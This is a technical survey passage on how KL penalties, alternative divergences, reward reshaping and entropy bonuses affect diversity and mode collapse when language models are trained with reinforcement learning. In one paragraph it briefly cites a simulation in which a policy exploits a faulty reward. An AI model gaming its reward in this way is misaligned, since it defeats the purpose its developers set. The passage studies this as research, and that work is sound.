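In 2023, when rewards still usually came from a learned reward model, researchers varied the KL coefficient β and measured diversity directly. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. The reference model was LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning on human summaries. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at each of four values of β (0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1).

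The researchers measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, computing how far apart the summaries lay in a sentence-embedding space, and using a classifier to find summaries that contradicted or implied one another. At β = 0.05, when all 16 summaries described the same post, the trained policy's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's on the first two measures. The classifier measure showed no meaningful difference.

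Raising the KL coefficient β made the summaries of each post less diverse and generally worse. This conflicts with the theory, in which the optimal policy approaches the reference model as β grows. The reference model's summaries were more varied than the trained policy's, so at some point a stronger penalty should have increased diversity. A policy that became both worse and less diverse had not reached its optimum.

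The published results do not identify the cause, but one possibility is noise. If the code estimated the penalty with k1, as early RLHF systems did, the noise in the reward would grow in proportion to β. The researchers also rescaled the advantages to a standard size, so at high β much of the remaining signal could have been noise from the penalty. The experiment was unusual in other ways, such as freezing 80 per cent of the layers, and it covered only one model and one task. The result is a warning that raising β can fail to preserve diversity, but it is too little evidence to show that a KL penalty generally reduces diversity.

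The same experiment also compared summaries of different posts, one per post. The trained policy's summaries were again less varied than the supervised model's, but by a much smaller margin. The researchers took this as evidence of mode collapse across inputs, in which the policy drifts towards one style whatever the prompt. As a check, they used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. On the first two measures, these were about as varied across posts as the supervised model's ordinary summaries, or more varied, so the reward model's preferences alone could not explain the drop in diversity.

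However, a drop in pooled variety is weak evidence of such drift, because pooled variety includes the variety within each prompt. The embedding measure is one minus the cosine similarity, which equals half the squared distance between unit-length embeddings. Averaged over pairs of summaries of different posts, it equals the spread within a post plus the spread between the posts' average embeddings. The spread within a post fell by a lot and the total fell by a little, so the spread between posts must have risen. On this measure, the trained policy's summaries depended more on the post than the supervised model's did. Embedding distance is not mutual information, and the summaries could still have developed a shared style in features that the embedding ignores, but the numbers are consistent with a loss of within-prompt diversity without a loss of input dependence.

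*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured diversity after each stage of a training pipeline to find where the narrowing arises. It found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of finished outputs. A policy's token entropy may therefore change differently from the number of kinds of answer it gives.

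### A path-finding test in which the penalty preserved solutions

There is no agreed list of correct summaries, so nobody can count how many good ones a policy no longer produces. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a task whose correct responses can be counted. A prompt names two nodes in a directed graph, and a correct response is any valid path from one to the other. The graph had 100 nodes, with a 15 per cent chance of each possible edge. The model, a single-layer transformer, first learned from ten random paths for each training pair and then received a reward of 1 for every valid path it produced.

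To measure diversity, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each pair and counted the distinct correct paths. Without a penalty, the policy reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, but the count kept falling until the policy produced a single path for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs also began to fall as diversity disappeared. With a KL penalty, the policy kept many paths but reached a lower training accuracy. Among the several coefficients tested, larger ones gave more distinct paths and lower accuracy.

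Theorem 4.4 of the paper describes the policies at which such training can settle. Let q(k) be the policy's probability of choosing node k as the next step, q₀(k) the starting model's probability, and p(k) the probability that a path through k ends up valid. Writing β for the coefficient, every possible next node satisfies one of two conditions:

q(k) = 0, or q(k) ∝ q₀(k) · exp(p(k)/β)

The second condition has the form of the closed-form optimum, applied to one step at a time. If the policy completes every path correctly after a valid step, p(k) is 1 for all valid nodes and they keep their original proportions. The first condition weakens the protection, because a policy that has entirely stopped choosing a valid node can remain in that state. A step it never samples contributes nothing to the update. A softmax policy does not reach a probability of exactly zero in finite time, but with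 N samples, a probability far below 1/N has much the same effect.

The formula also explains how a penalty can hold back a weak model. Suppose that only one next node is valid and β = 0.2. If the starting model chose that node 30 per cent of the time, its stable probability is 98 per cent. If the starting model chose it 1 per cent of the time, the stable probability is only 60 per cent. Weakness at this step also reduces the incentive to correct the step before it. Suppose that the earlier step also had one valid node, which the starting model chose 1 per cent of the time. Choosing that node leads to success only 60 per cent of the time, so p(k) is 0.6 instead of 1, and the node's stable probability is 17 per cent instead of 60. The policy then completes both steps about 10 per cent of the time.

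(The optimum for whole responses is stricter still. It would give this two-step path only about 1.5 per cent, because it charges for the unlikelihood of both steps together. Two runs with the same β can have quite different targets if one of them applies the penalty step by step.)

Wang, Shen and colleagues also tested the weakness directly by changing the training set to include pairs the model had not seen during supervised fine-tuning and to leave out some that it had. Strong penalties kept the model from learning the new pairs. With no penalty, the model learned them but gradually forgot the omitted ones. A coefficient of 0.0001 gave the best balance. These results concern accuracy when the model always takes its most likely next step, so they do not show how many paths it retained.

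This experiment gives the clearest evidence that a KL penalty can preserve distinct correct solutions, but it used a model far smaller than any useful language model. The researchers argue from their theorem that the penalty helps capable base models and hinders weak ones, which would explain the conflicting reports about it. The runs on unseen pairs support the claim about weak models. Neither the theorem nor the runs explain why a stronger penalty reduced variety in the summarisation experiment, where the supervised model was already competent.

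### Verifiable rewards and pass@k

In RLVR the natural test is pass@k, since a model that has lost rare solutions should gain less from extra attempts. With a binary reward, the optimum makes a definite prediction. If the reference model solves a prompt with probability p, the optimal policy solves it with probability

p · exp(1/β) / [ p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p ]

This is never smaller than p, so at the optimum pass@k is at least as high as the reference model's on every training prompt, for any k. At β = 0.1, the success rate on a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts would rise to 96 per cent. A run whose pass@k is lower than the reference model's on the training problems has not reached the penalised optimum.

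Pass@k often falls when models are trained without the penalty. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, used GRPO without a KL term to train three instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the trained models scored below their starting points on both pass@16 and pass@32. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one model's pass@1 rose while its pass@16 and pass@32 fell. The same happened on competition mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on harder problems.

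Leaving out the penalty does not always cause this loss. Ba and colleagues also maximised the same reward with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and combine the ones that score well. This method raised average pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting model's in both settings, but it raised pass@1 less than GRPO did.

The experiment measured the problem but did not include GRPO with a penalty. Shah and colleagues ran that comparison but reported average accuracy, which does not determine pass@k. The available evidence therefore does not settle whether a KL penalty preserves pass@k in RLVR. In the grade-school runs, performance also fell on questions unlike the training problems. A penalty may not prevent this, because it acts only on training prompts and its effect on other prompts depends on how much it transfers through the shared weights.

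### Dropping the penalty or moving the reference model

Developers who leave out the penalty usually do so for reasons other than diversity. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open-source RL system from 2025, as an example of work that argues against any KL penalty, on the grounds that the policy should be free to explore far from its starting point and that training needs less memory without a reference model. A frozen reference copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and using it also requires computing its probabilities for every sampled token.

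The argument about exploration is stronger for long reasoning than for short answers, because the divergence accumulates over tokens. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token is small, but it adds up to 200 nats over 4,000 tokens. If the code sums the penalty over the response, a β of 0.005 subtracts one point of reward, as much as a correct answer adds. A model that must learn to write in a very different way would incur this penalty on every response.

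"Exploration" here can mean moving far from the reference model or trying many different responses. Removing the KL penalty lets the policy move to responses that the reference model would almost never write. But the penalty also contains an entropy bonus, so removing it takes away some of the pressure against certainty at each step. A policy may therefore move further from its starting point while trying fewer alternatives. Entropy collapsed in the *ReToolSQL* run without a KL penalty, which shows that removing the penalty is not enough to keep a policy exploring.

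Developers can choose whether to use a KL penalty with current tools. Shah and colleagues list settings that put the k1 estimator in the reward in three widely used training libraries (VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL), while a fourth, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL term from the loss. The GRPO objective in the 2026 experiments by Ba and colleagues has no KL term, consistent with the trend Lambert describes among reasoning models. An experiment that reports using "GRPO" therefore may or may not have included the penalty.

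A compromise is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues report, citing earlier work on asynchronous training, that regular resets of this kind can close the gap in performance between runs with and without a penalty. The closed form shows why. If each stage reached its optimum before the next reset, then after n stages the policy would be

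πₙ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/β)

Training in n stages, with the reference model reset to the current policy after each stage, has the same optimum as a single run with coefficient β/n. In the example with two correct solutions, A at 8 per cent and B at 2 per cent, one stage with β = 1 limits accuracy to 23 per cent. Five stages raise the limit to 94 per cent, and A remains four times as likely as B. The strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model within each stage, but the total distance the policy can move from the original model grows with the number of stages.

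In practice, the proportions may change. With β = 0.1 and exact gradients, the ratio of A to B rises from 4 to about 32 before the penalty brings it back down. A reset at the peak would make 32 to 1 the new reference ratio, and the penalty would then preserve the imbalance it had been correcting. A reset also builds any losses from sampling noise into the new reference. Resets therefore suit a developer whose main concern is that the penalty has stopped progress. Someone who wants to keep rare methods should check before each reset that the policy still produces them.

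### When the penalty is likely to help

The same two solutions show how weakly the penalty can protect diversity. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 2.53 nats from the reference model, while one that gives A and B in the original 80–20 proportion has a divergence of 2.30 nats. Losing B therefore increases the penalty by 0.22β. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, this increase is about 0.02 at β = 0.1 and about 0.0002 at β = 0.001.

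Because A and B earn the same reward, even the smaller penalty would eventually restore the balance between them if training had no noise. In a run of a few hundred updates, however, a penalty that small is unlikely to overcome random differences in how often the policy samples each solution. Small coefficients can still be useful for other purposes, as the 0.005 in asynchronous training and the 0.0001 in path-finding show, but a penalty that stabilises training may not preserve rare solutions.

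A short training run may end before a weak KL penalty has corrected the policy's early shift towards common solutions. Longer training gives the penalty more time to correct this, but it also leaves more time for the policy to lose solutions permanently.

The penalty can only preserve diversity that the reference model already has. If the reference model solves most training problems at least occasionally, and by several methods, a moderate β can raise accuracy while keeping those methods in use. A developer can check this before training by sampling many responses per problem and counting the distinct correct ones. If the reference model rarely succeeds, a β large enough to preserve variety will mostly preserve wrong answers. More supervised training or a better starting checkpoint is then likely to improve diversity more than any choice of β.

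## Does another divergence or another training target keep more solutions?

Many researchers blame lost diversity on the direction of the standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), known as the reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and pushes the policy towards a single solution. They propose the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which they call "mass-covering" because it penalises a policy for dropping anything the reference model does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute this explanation and attribute the loss of diversity to the distribution that training aims for, which depends on the rewards, the reference model and β as well as on the penalty.

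### Where the mode-seeking explanation comes from

The two labels come from problems in which a simple distribution has to approximate a complicated one. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) gives the usual example, a target with two equal bell-shaped peaks and an approximation that can have only one. Suppose the peaks lie at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two candidate approximations then have these divergences, in nats:

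| Approximation | Forward KL from the target | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|
| One wide curve centred on 0 (standard deviation 3.2) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| One narrow curve centred on 3 (standard deviation 1) | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The forward KL weights errors by the target's probabilities, so missing a whole peak makes the divergence very large. Minimising it gives the wide curve, which covers both peaks but also places a lot of probability in the empty gap between them. The reverse KL weights errors by the approximation's own probabilities. Missing a peak then adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, so minimising the reverse KL gives the narrow curve.

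The result depends on restricting the approximation to a single peak. An approximation that can have two peaks can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this with a table of freely adjustable probabilities, and minimising either divergence recovered both peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar example with a reward. If the reward is β times the log of the ratio of a two-peaked target to the reference distribution, the optimum under the ordinary reverse-KL penalty is that two-peaked target.

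A language model can give several solutions to one prompt, so it resembles the flexible table more than the single bell curve. But it is not fully flexible, because all prompts share the same weights and training stops early. The direction of the divergence could therefore matter in practice, even if it does not matter in the ideal case.

### What another penalty does to the optimum

The idea of replacing the reverse KL predates RLVR. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, applied it to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They considered the family of f-divergences, which have the form Σ π₀(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) for a convex function f. Forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence all belong to it. For these three, the optimum is

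π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · g((r(x, y) − λ)/β)

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reported that other divergences gave a better balance of reward and diversity. The evidence from that period was mixed, and *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites earlier work in which mode-seeking divergences often performed better.

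The factor g in the formula depends on a response only through its reward, so the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties keep the reference model's proportions between equally rewarded solutions, just as the reverse KL does. At least at the optimum, switching among these penalties cannot make a rare correct method more common relative to a frequent one.

With unequal rewards, the penalties differ. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the forward KL, which is

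π*(y|x) = β · π₀(y|x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

with Λ a constant slightly above the highest reward. Take the earlier example, in which the reference model gives correct solution A with probability 0.08 and correct solution B with probability 0.02. The formulas give these optima:

| Setting | Wrong answers, reverse KL | Ratio of A to B, reverse KL | Wrong answers, forward KL | Ratio of A to B, forward KL |
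|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, equal rewards | 0.04% | 4 | 8.9% | 4 |
| β = 0.1, B earns 0.9 | 0.05% | 10.9 | 8.9% | 49 |
| β = 0.01, B earns 0.9 | almost 0 | 88,000 | 0.9% | 500 |

At β = 0.1, the supposedly mass-covering forward KL leaves B with a smaller share of responses than the reverse KL does. At β = 0.01 it leaves B with a much larger share than the reverse KL does, because the ratio grows roughly in proportion to 1/β instead of exponentially. B then makes up about 0.2 per cent of responses, so it is still sampled occasionally. The forward KL also preserves wrong answers, because the reference model produces those too.

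Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two. It averages the KL divergences from the policy and from the reference model to an equal mixture of both, and it never exceeds log 2. A Jensen–Shannon penalty can therefore subtract at most β log 2 (about 0.69β) from the objective, however many solutions the policy drops.

Forward KL keeps more of the old behaviour, but it also gives less protection than reverse KL against strange new behaviour. This matters when a policy can exploit a faulty reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulated a policy that puts 5 per cent of its probability on a kind of output far from anything in the reference distribution. In one setting, this raised the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. The forward KL rises much less because it averages over the reference model's outputs, which almost never include the new kind.

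### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target distribution lacks most of the diversity before training begins, so a policy that fits it well cannot be diverse. If two responses have equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's imbalance between them. If their rewards differ, a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model.

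They also work out when two responses, y₁ and y₂, are equally likely in the target:

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · [log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂)]

In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, a common kind of answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05. A rarer kind had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of −5.95. The equation predicts that the optimised policy will switch from favouring the common answer to favouring the rarer one as β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.1. Lowering β can therefore help a rare solution, but only if it has a higher reward than the common one.

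Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that the equation holds for every good response. It has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold for a good response, such as a reward of 1.
2. Among the good responses in the batch, take the one that the reference model finds most likely as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β · [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

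In the example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B's reward rises to about 1.14. The target then gives A and B almost exactly half the probability each, and wrong answers still get less than 0.1 per cent.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both equally. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, across several values of β, ended up giving only one number, usually the 1 that the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often. The collapse under the ordinary penalty only partly supports the researchers' diagnosis. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's proportions, so a model that sometimes said 2 should still do so at the optimum. Complete collapse suggests that training, which reinforces whichever answer is ahead, made the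 imbalance larger than the target's.

On open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of response before training and 3.96 after GRPO. MARA gave 4.14 with a reverse KL and 4.62 with a forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result suggests a real gain. A diversity measure based on sentence embeddings fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 in every trained model, including those trained with MARA. In drug design, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules on average for the same number of reward evaluations (6,834 against 6,569 in one test). The number of structurally different groups did not increase (59 against 67), so the extra molecules were mostly variations on known structures.

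The training method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, which becomes a problem for long reasoning. A solution with many possible wordings gets more total probability than one with few. A correct response whose log-probability is 200 nats below the anchor's also gets a bonus of 2 at β = 0.01, twice the reward for being right. Longer responses are usually less likely, so this bonus could encourage padding. The random-number task is too short to reveal the problem.

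### Tests of forward and Jensen–Shannon penalties

The main experiments in favour of changing the divergence come from Li, Zhou and colleagues. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt and divide the prompts into two sets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts with at least six correct responses form the "near-perfect" set. The rest form the "exploration" set, on which the model trains for reward with no penalty. On the near-perfect set, it trains only to stay close to stored correct responses from before training, with either a forward-KL or a Jensen–Shannon loss. This amounts to rehearsal and needs no reference model in memory during training.

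The researchers trained the model to write database queries on the Bird benchmark and also tested it on a second benchmark, Spider. "Greedy" means the model always takes its most likely next token. The figures are percentages, and the Jensen–Shannon row uses a penalty coefficient of 0.2.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
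| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally, and every trained model had a lower pass@16 than the original. The new penalties did better on tasks outside the training data. On six mathematics tests, the original model's average pass@k was 60.4 per cent. After training on queries, it was 61.0 with the forward KL and 60.2 with Jensen–Shannon, but 48.5 with the reverse KL and 52.4 with no penalty. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics itself raised the average from 65.4 to 70.4 with the forward KL, 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon and 68.0 with the reverse KL.

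These results support rehearsal more clearly than they support a particular divergence. With the same division of prompts but a Jensen–Shannon coefficient of only 0.01, pass@16 on Bird was 68.1, close to the result for plain GRPO, so the gain came from the penalty and not from removing easy prompts. When the researchers applied both losses to all prompts, pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the original model, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4. More rehearsal therefore preserved more solutions but limited the improvement in greedy accuracy. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, which would require testing a reverse KL equally carefully on the same stored prompts.

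Li, Zhou and colleagues also divide the test problems into those that the original model solved in eight attempts and those it did not. The "keep rate" is the share of the first group that the trained model still solves, and the "exploration rate" is the share of the second group that it solves. Models trained with a reverse KL or no penalty kept only about 85 per cent of the first group. The reverse KL had a high keep rate on Bird, but its rate on Spider was about the same as GRPO's. Jensen–Shannon had the higher exploration rate on Bird, and the forward KL had the higher rate on Spider, so the new penalties also helped models solve new problems.

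Both rates are partly due to chance, because a model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time has only a 57 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A second round with the same model would therefore appear to lose 43 per cent of such problems. Running the original model twice would show how much of the missing 15 per cent is real forgetting. The same paper reports that a reverse-KL model used a single style of solution while a forward-KL model used several. Comparing styles measures diversity more directly than pass@k does, but it is a weaker guide to how many problems a model can solve.

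The implementation of the reverse KL also matters. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* keeps the reverse direction but adds the log-ratios of all later tokens to each token's penalty. The usual penalty in the loss omits these later terms. In the main mathematics test with a larger model, adding them improved pass@16 and kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to the reverse direction may therefore come from poor implementation.

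*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the two directions of the KL divergence in a different role and found that the forward KL did much better. The comparison distribution was a version of the current policy modified to protect unlikely but plausible tokens. It was only a rough guide, so forcing the policy to match it closely did harm. If that explanation is right, the best direction depends on how much one trusts the comparison distribution.

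### Matching a distribution shaped by rewards

Some methods keep reward training but give it a more varied target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one, FlowRL, whose target probabilities are proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α sets how sharply the target favours high rewards. Converting these values into probabilities requires dividing them by their sum over all possible responses, so FlowRL trains an additional component to estimate that sum. FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL, and the paper argues that this leaves it open to collapse.

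The paper's own method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), avoids the enormous sum by considering only the sampled group. For each response i in the group, it computes two shares:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α)

qᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

Here φᵢ is the response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between p and q to the GRPO loss, with a coefficient λ. Li, Li and colleagues justify this term as an approximation to the forward KL, whose gradient can become very large when the policy is almost certain. Two correct responses of the same length and reward get equal shares in p, so the added loss pushes their probabilities toward each other, regardless of how often each one appeared.

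DMPO was tested on hard optimisation problems, such as planning short routes, where many answers are valid but few are close to the best. It scored 43.9 per cent for solution quality on text problems, compared with 40.1 for GRPO, and 43.1 compared with 38.4 on problems with images. Gains on mathematics and on unrelated tasks were about 2 per cent. The quality score does not count different solutions, so it cannot show that DMPO kept more of them, although the better solutions suggest that the policy searched more effectively.

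Because DMPO averages over tokens, a perfect match does not make the probabilities of whole responses proportional to exp(r/α), contrary to the paper's claim. With α = 1 and two 100-token responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, a perfect match makes the ratio of their average token probabilities exp(0.1), or about 1.105. The ratio for the whole responses is the hundredth power of that, about 22,000. DMPO can therefore preserve equally good solutions while strongly favouring one that is slightly better. It also adds two settings to tune, and it cannot help preserve a solution that no sample contains.

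### Dividing the reward by how often an outcome occurs

Sinha and colleagues go after the advantage that common answers have during training. Their inverse probability scaling maximises

E[ r(o) / p(o) ]

where o is the outcome of a response, such as its final answer, and p(o) is the policy's current probability of that outcome. The procedure treats p(o) as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. In practice it uses the share of the group that reached the outcome, with a lower limit to prevent extreme values.

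Suppose a group of 16 contains four copies of A, one of B and 11 wrong answers. Each A now receives a reward of 4 and the B receives 16, so both solutions get the same total reward. After GRPO subtracts the group mean of 2, the B is reinforced more strongly than the four copies of A combined (14 against 8, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). Training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equal rewards give an even split, and rewards of 1 and 0.9 give about 53 and 47 per cent.

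The researchers tested inverse probability scaling on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL each put most of their probability on one of the four regions, although both had an entropy bonus. Inverse probability scaling reached all four, and its distance from the ideal distribution was about a ninth of theirs. In four dimensions, its distance was only about 30 per cent smaller. The paper also reports less collapse, with equal or better performance, on language-model and molecule tasks. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* had proposed a related fix, in which each action receives only a finite amount of reinforcement.

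Making probabilities proportional to rewards introduces a sensitivity to small rewards for wrong outcomes. If each of a thousand wrong outcomes earned 0.01 for partial credit and each of two right ones earned 1, the wrong outcomes would have 83 per cent of the target probability. The method also needs a rule for which responses count as the same outcome. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematical problem, all correct responses count as one, and the method does nothing to preserve different ways of reaching that answer. An outcome with a probability of 2 per cent appears in only 28 per cent of groups of 16 responses, so most updates still do nothing to help rare solutions.

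### Training for success in several attempts

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, address what they call sharpening, where RL concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily. They replace the expected reward with pass@k and keep the reverse-KL penalty. With binary rewards, the optimum has the standard form, except that each prompt gets its own coefficient:

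β_eff(x) = β / [ k · (1 − p*(x))^(k−1) ]

Here p*(x) is the optimal policy's success rate on the prompt. p*(x) and β_eff depend on each other, and a single equation linking p*(x) to the reference model's success rate determines both. β_eff rises as success becomes more likely, because another correct response adds little when one of k attempts would probably succeed anyway.

Solving that equation for k = 8 gives these success rates for a single attempt:

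| Reference model's success rate | Ordinary optimum, β = 1 | Pass@8 optimum, β = 1 | Ordinary optimum, β = 0.1 | Pass@8 optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 51% | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 14% | 99.6% | 35% |

At β = 1, the new objective shifts effort from the easy prompt to the hard one, as Matrenok and colleagues describe. At β = 0.1, it reduces single-attempt success on both. It pushes harder than ordinary training only where p* is below about 26 per cent. With a small β, the ordinary optimum already has an almost perfect pass@8, so any advantage of the new objective must come from the limits of real training. In a finite run, the model may learn more on hard prompts if less of the training goes to perfecting its answers to easy ones.

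KAPPO first samples responses from the reference model to estimate its success rate on each prompt. It then runs an existing algorithm with the adjusted coefficient or a correspondingly scaled reward. In tests on mathematics and code, it matched a method that optimises pass@k directly from groups of responses, with a fraction of the sampling. Scaling the rewards before GRPO normalises them would have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so GRPO needs the adjustment to be made elsewhere.

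The objective can keep more problems solvable, but it does not balance the methods used to solve a given problem. All correct responses to a prompt share the same coefficient and reward, so A remains four times as likely as B. The initial estimate is also least reliable for the hardest prompts. If the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 16 samples have an 85 per cent chance of containing no success, in which case the procedure cannot distinguish a problem the model rarely solves from one it never solves.

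## Does an entropy bonus produce useful diversity?

An entropy bonus can stop training from making a policy nearly deterministic. But it rewards randomness equally whether it comes from a second way of solving a problem or from unsuitable words, and in a language model the unsuitable words are often easier to add. Methods that add randomness only at certain positions, or that adjust the updates that remove it, have usually done better in their developers' tests.

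### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, gave the explanation on which most later work builds. For a small update at one position, the change in token entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(v), Δz(v) )

Δz(v) is the change in the logit of token v, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely and rises when it raises the logits of unlikely ones.

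In the simplest policy-gradient training, the average change in the logit of token v is η · π(v) · A(v), where η is the step size, π(v) is the token's probability, and A(v) is the average advantage of responses that continue with v. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens. One has probability 0.8 and leads to a right answer 60 per cent of the time, and the other has probability 0.2 and leads to a right answer 40 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 56 per cent, so the advantages are +0.04 and −0.16. The update makes the more likely token even more likely, so entropy falls. If the success rates were swapped, entropy would rise. A competent model's more likely tokens are usually its better ones, so ordinary learning reduces entropy.

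Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. It predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change. The test used the actual logit changes, so it confirms the link between logits and entropy but does not explain why the logits changed as they did.

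Token entropy can fall quickly during training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and saw token entropy drop from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps. This happened whether they made one or eight updates on each batch of responses.

Clipping can add to the fall in entropy when each batch is used for several updates. With the usual upper limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent stops being reinforced once its probability reaches 1.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that reinforcing the tokens stopped by this limit would mostly have raised entropy. DAPO's "clip-higher" rule raises the limit to 28 per cent, which lets more of these updates through. But clipping is not the basic cause, because entropy also collapsed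 with one update per batch, when the policy is still the one that produced the samples and clipping has no effect.

### Four kinds of update

*PEAR* (2025) gives a common summary of Cui and colleagues' result, that updates with high probability and high advantage reduce entropy. This covers one case of four. Two later papers, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, and Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, derive the effect of a single sampled token. If the token has probability p and advantage A, entropy changes at the rate

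dH/dη = −A · Φ(p), with Φ(p) = p(ln p + H) − S

S is the sum of π(v)²(ln π(v) + H) over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every token at that position. Applied to the fruit example, where the reference model gives apple half the time, the formula produces these rates in nats per unit of step size:

| Sampled token | Probability | Rate when A = +1 | Rate when A = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1/2 | −0.168 | +0.168 |
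| Pear | 1/4 | +0.135 | −0.135 |
| Plum or quince | 1/8 each | +0.200 | −0.200 |

Reinforcing a likely token or discouraging an unlikely one lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely token or discouraging a likely one raises it. A method that only limits the reinforcement of likely tokens therefore doesn't address the entropy collapse caused by discouraging unlikely ones.

Luo, Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to sampling, since likely tokens turn up more often and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. But their own mathematics shows that frequency alone is not enough. The rates in the table average zero when weighted by how often each fruit appears, so if advantages did not depend on which token the policy chose, the frequent decreases in entropy from apple would cancel the rarer increases from the other fruits. Entropy falls on average only when likely tokens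 also tend to receive higher advantages, which is the covariance that Cui and colleagues identified.

### Does reward have to use up entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to training runs without entropy control:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is performance on test problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. This suggests that training increases reward by reducing entropy, and stops improving performance once no entropy is left.

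Later runs with entropy control depart from this pattern. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an improved GRPO baseline lost nearly all its entropy by step 1,000, and its accuracy on competition problems peaked at about the same time, much as the curve suggests. Luo, Sun and colleagues held entropy near 0.3 nats in a parallel run, and accuracy kept rising until step 5,000, although the curve predicts constant performance at constant entropy. The curve may still describe runs without entropy control well, but it does not limit what a model can learn at a given entropy.

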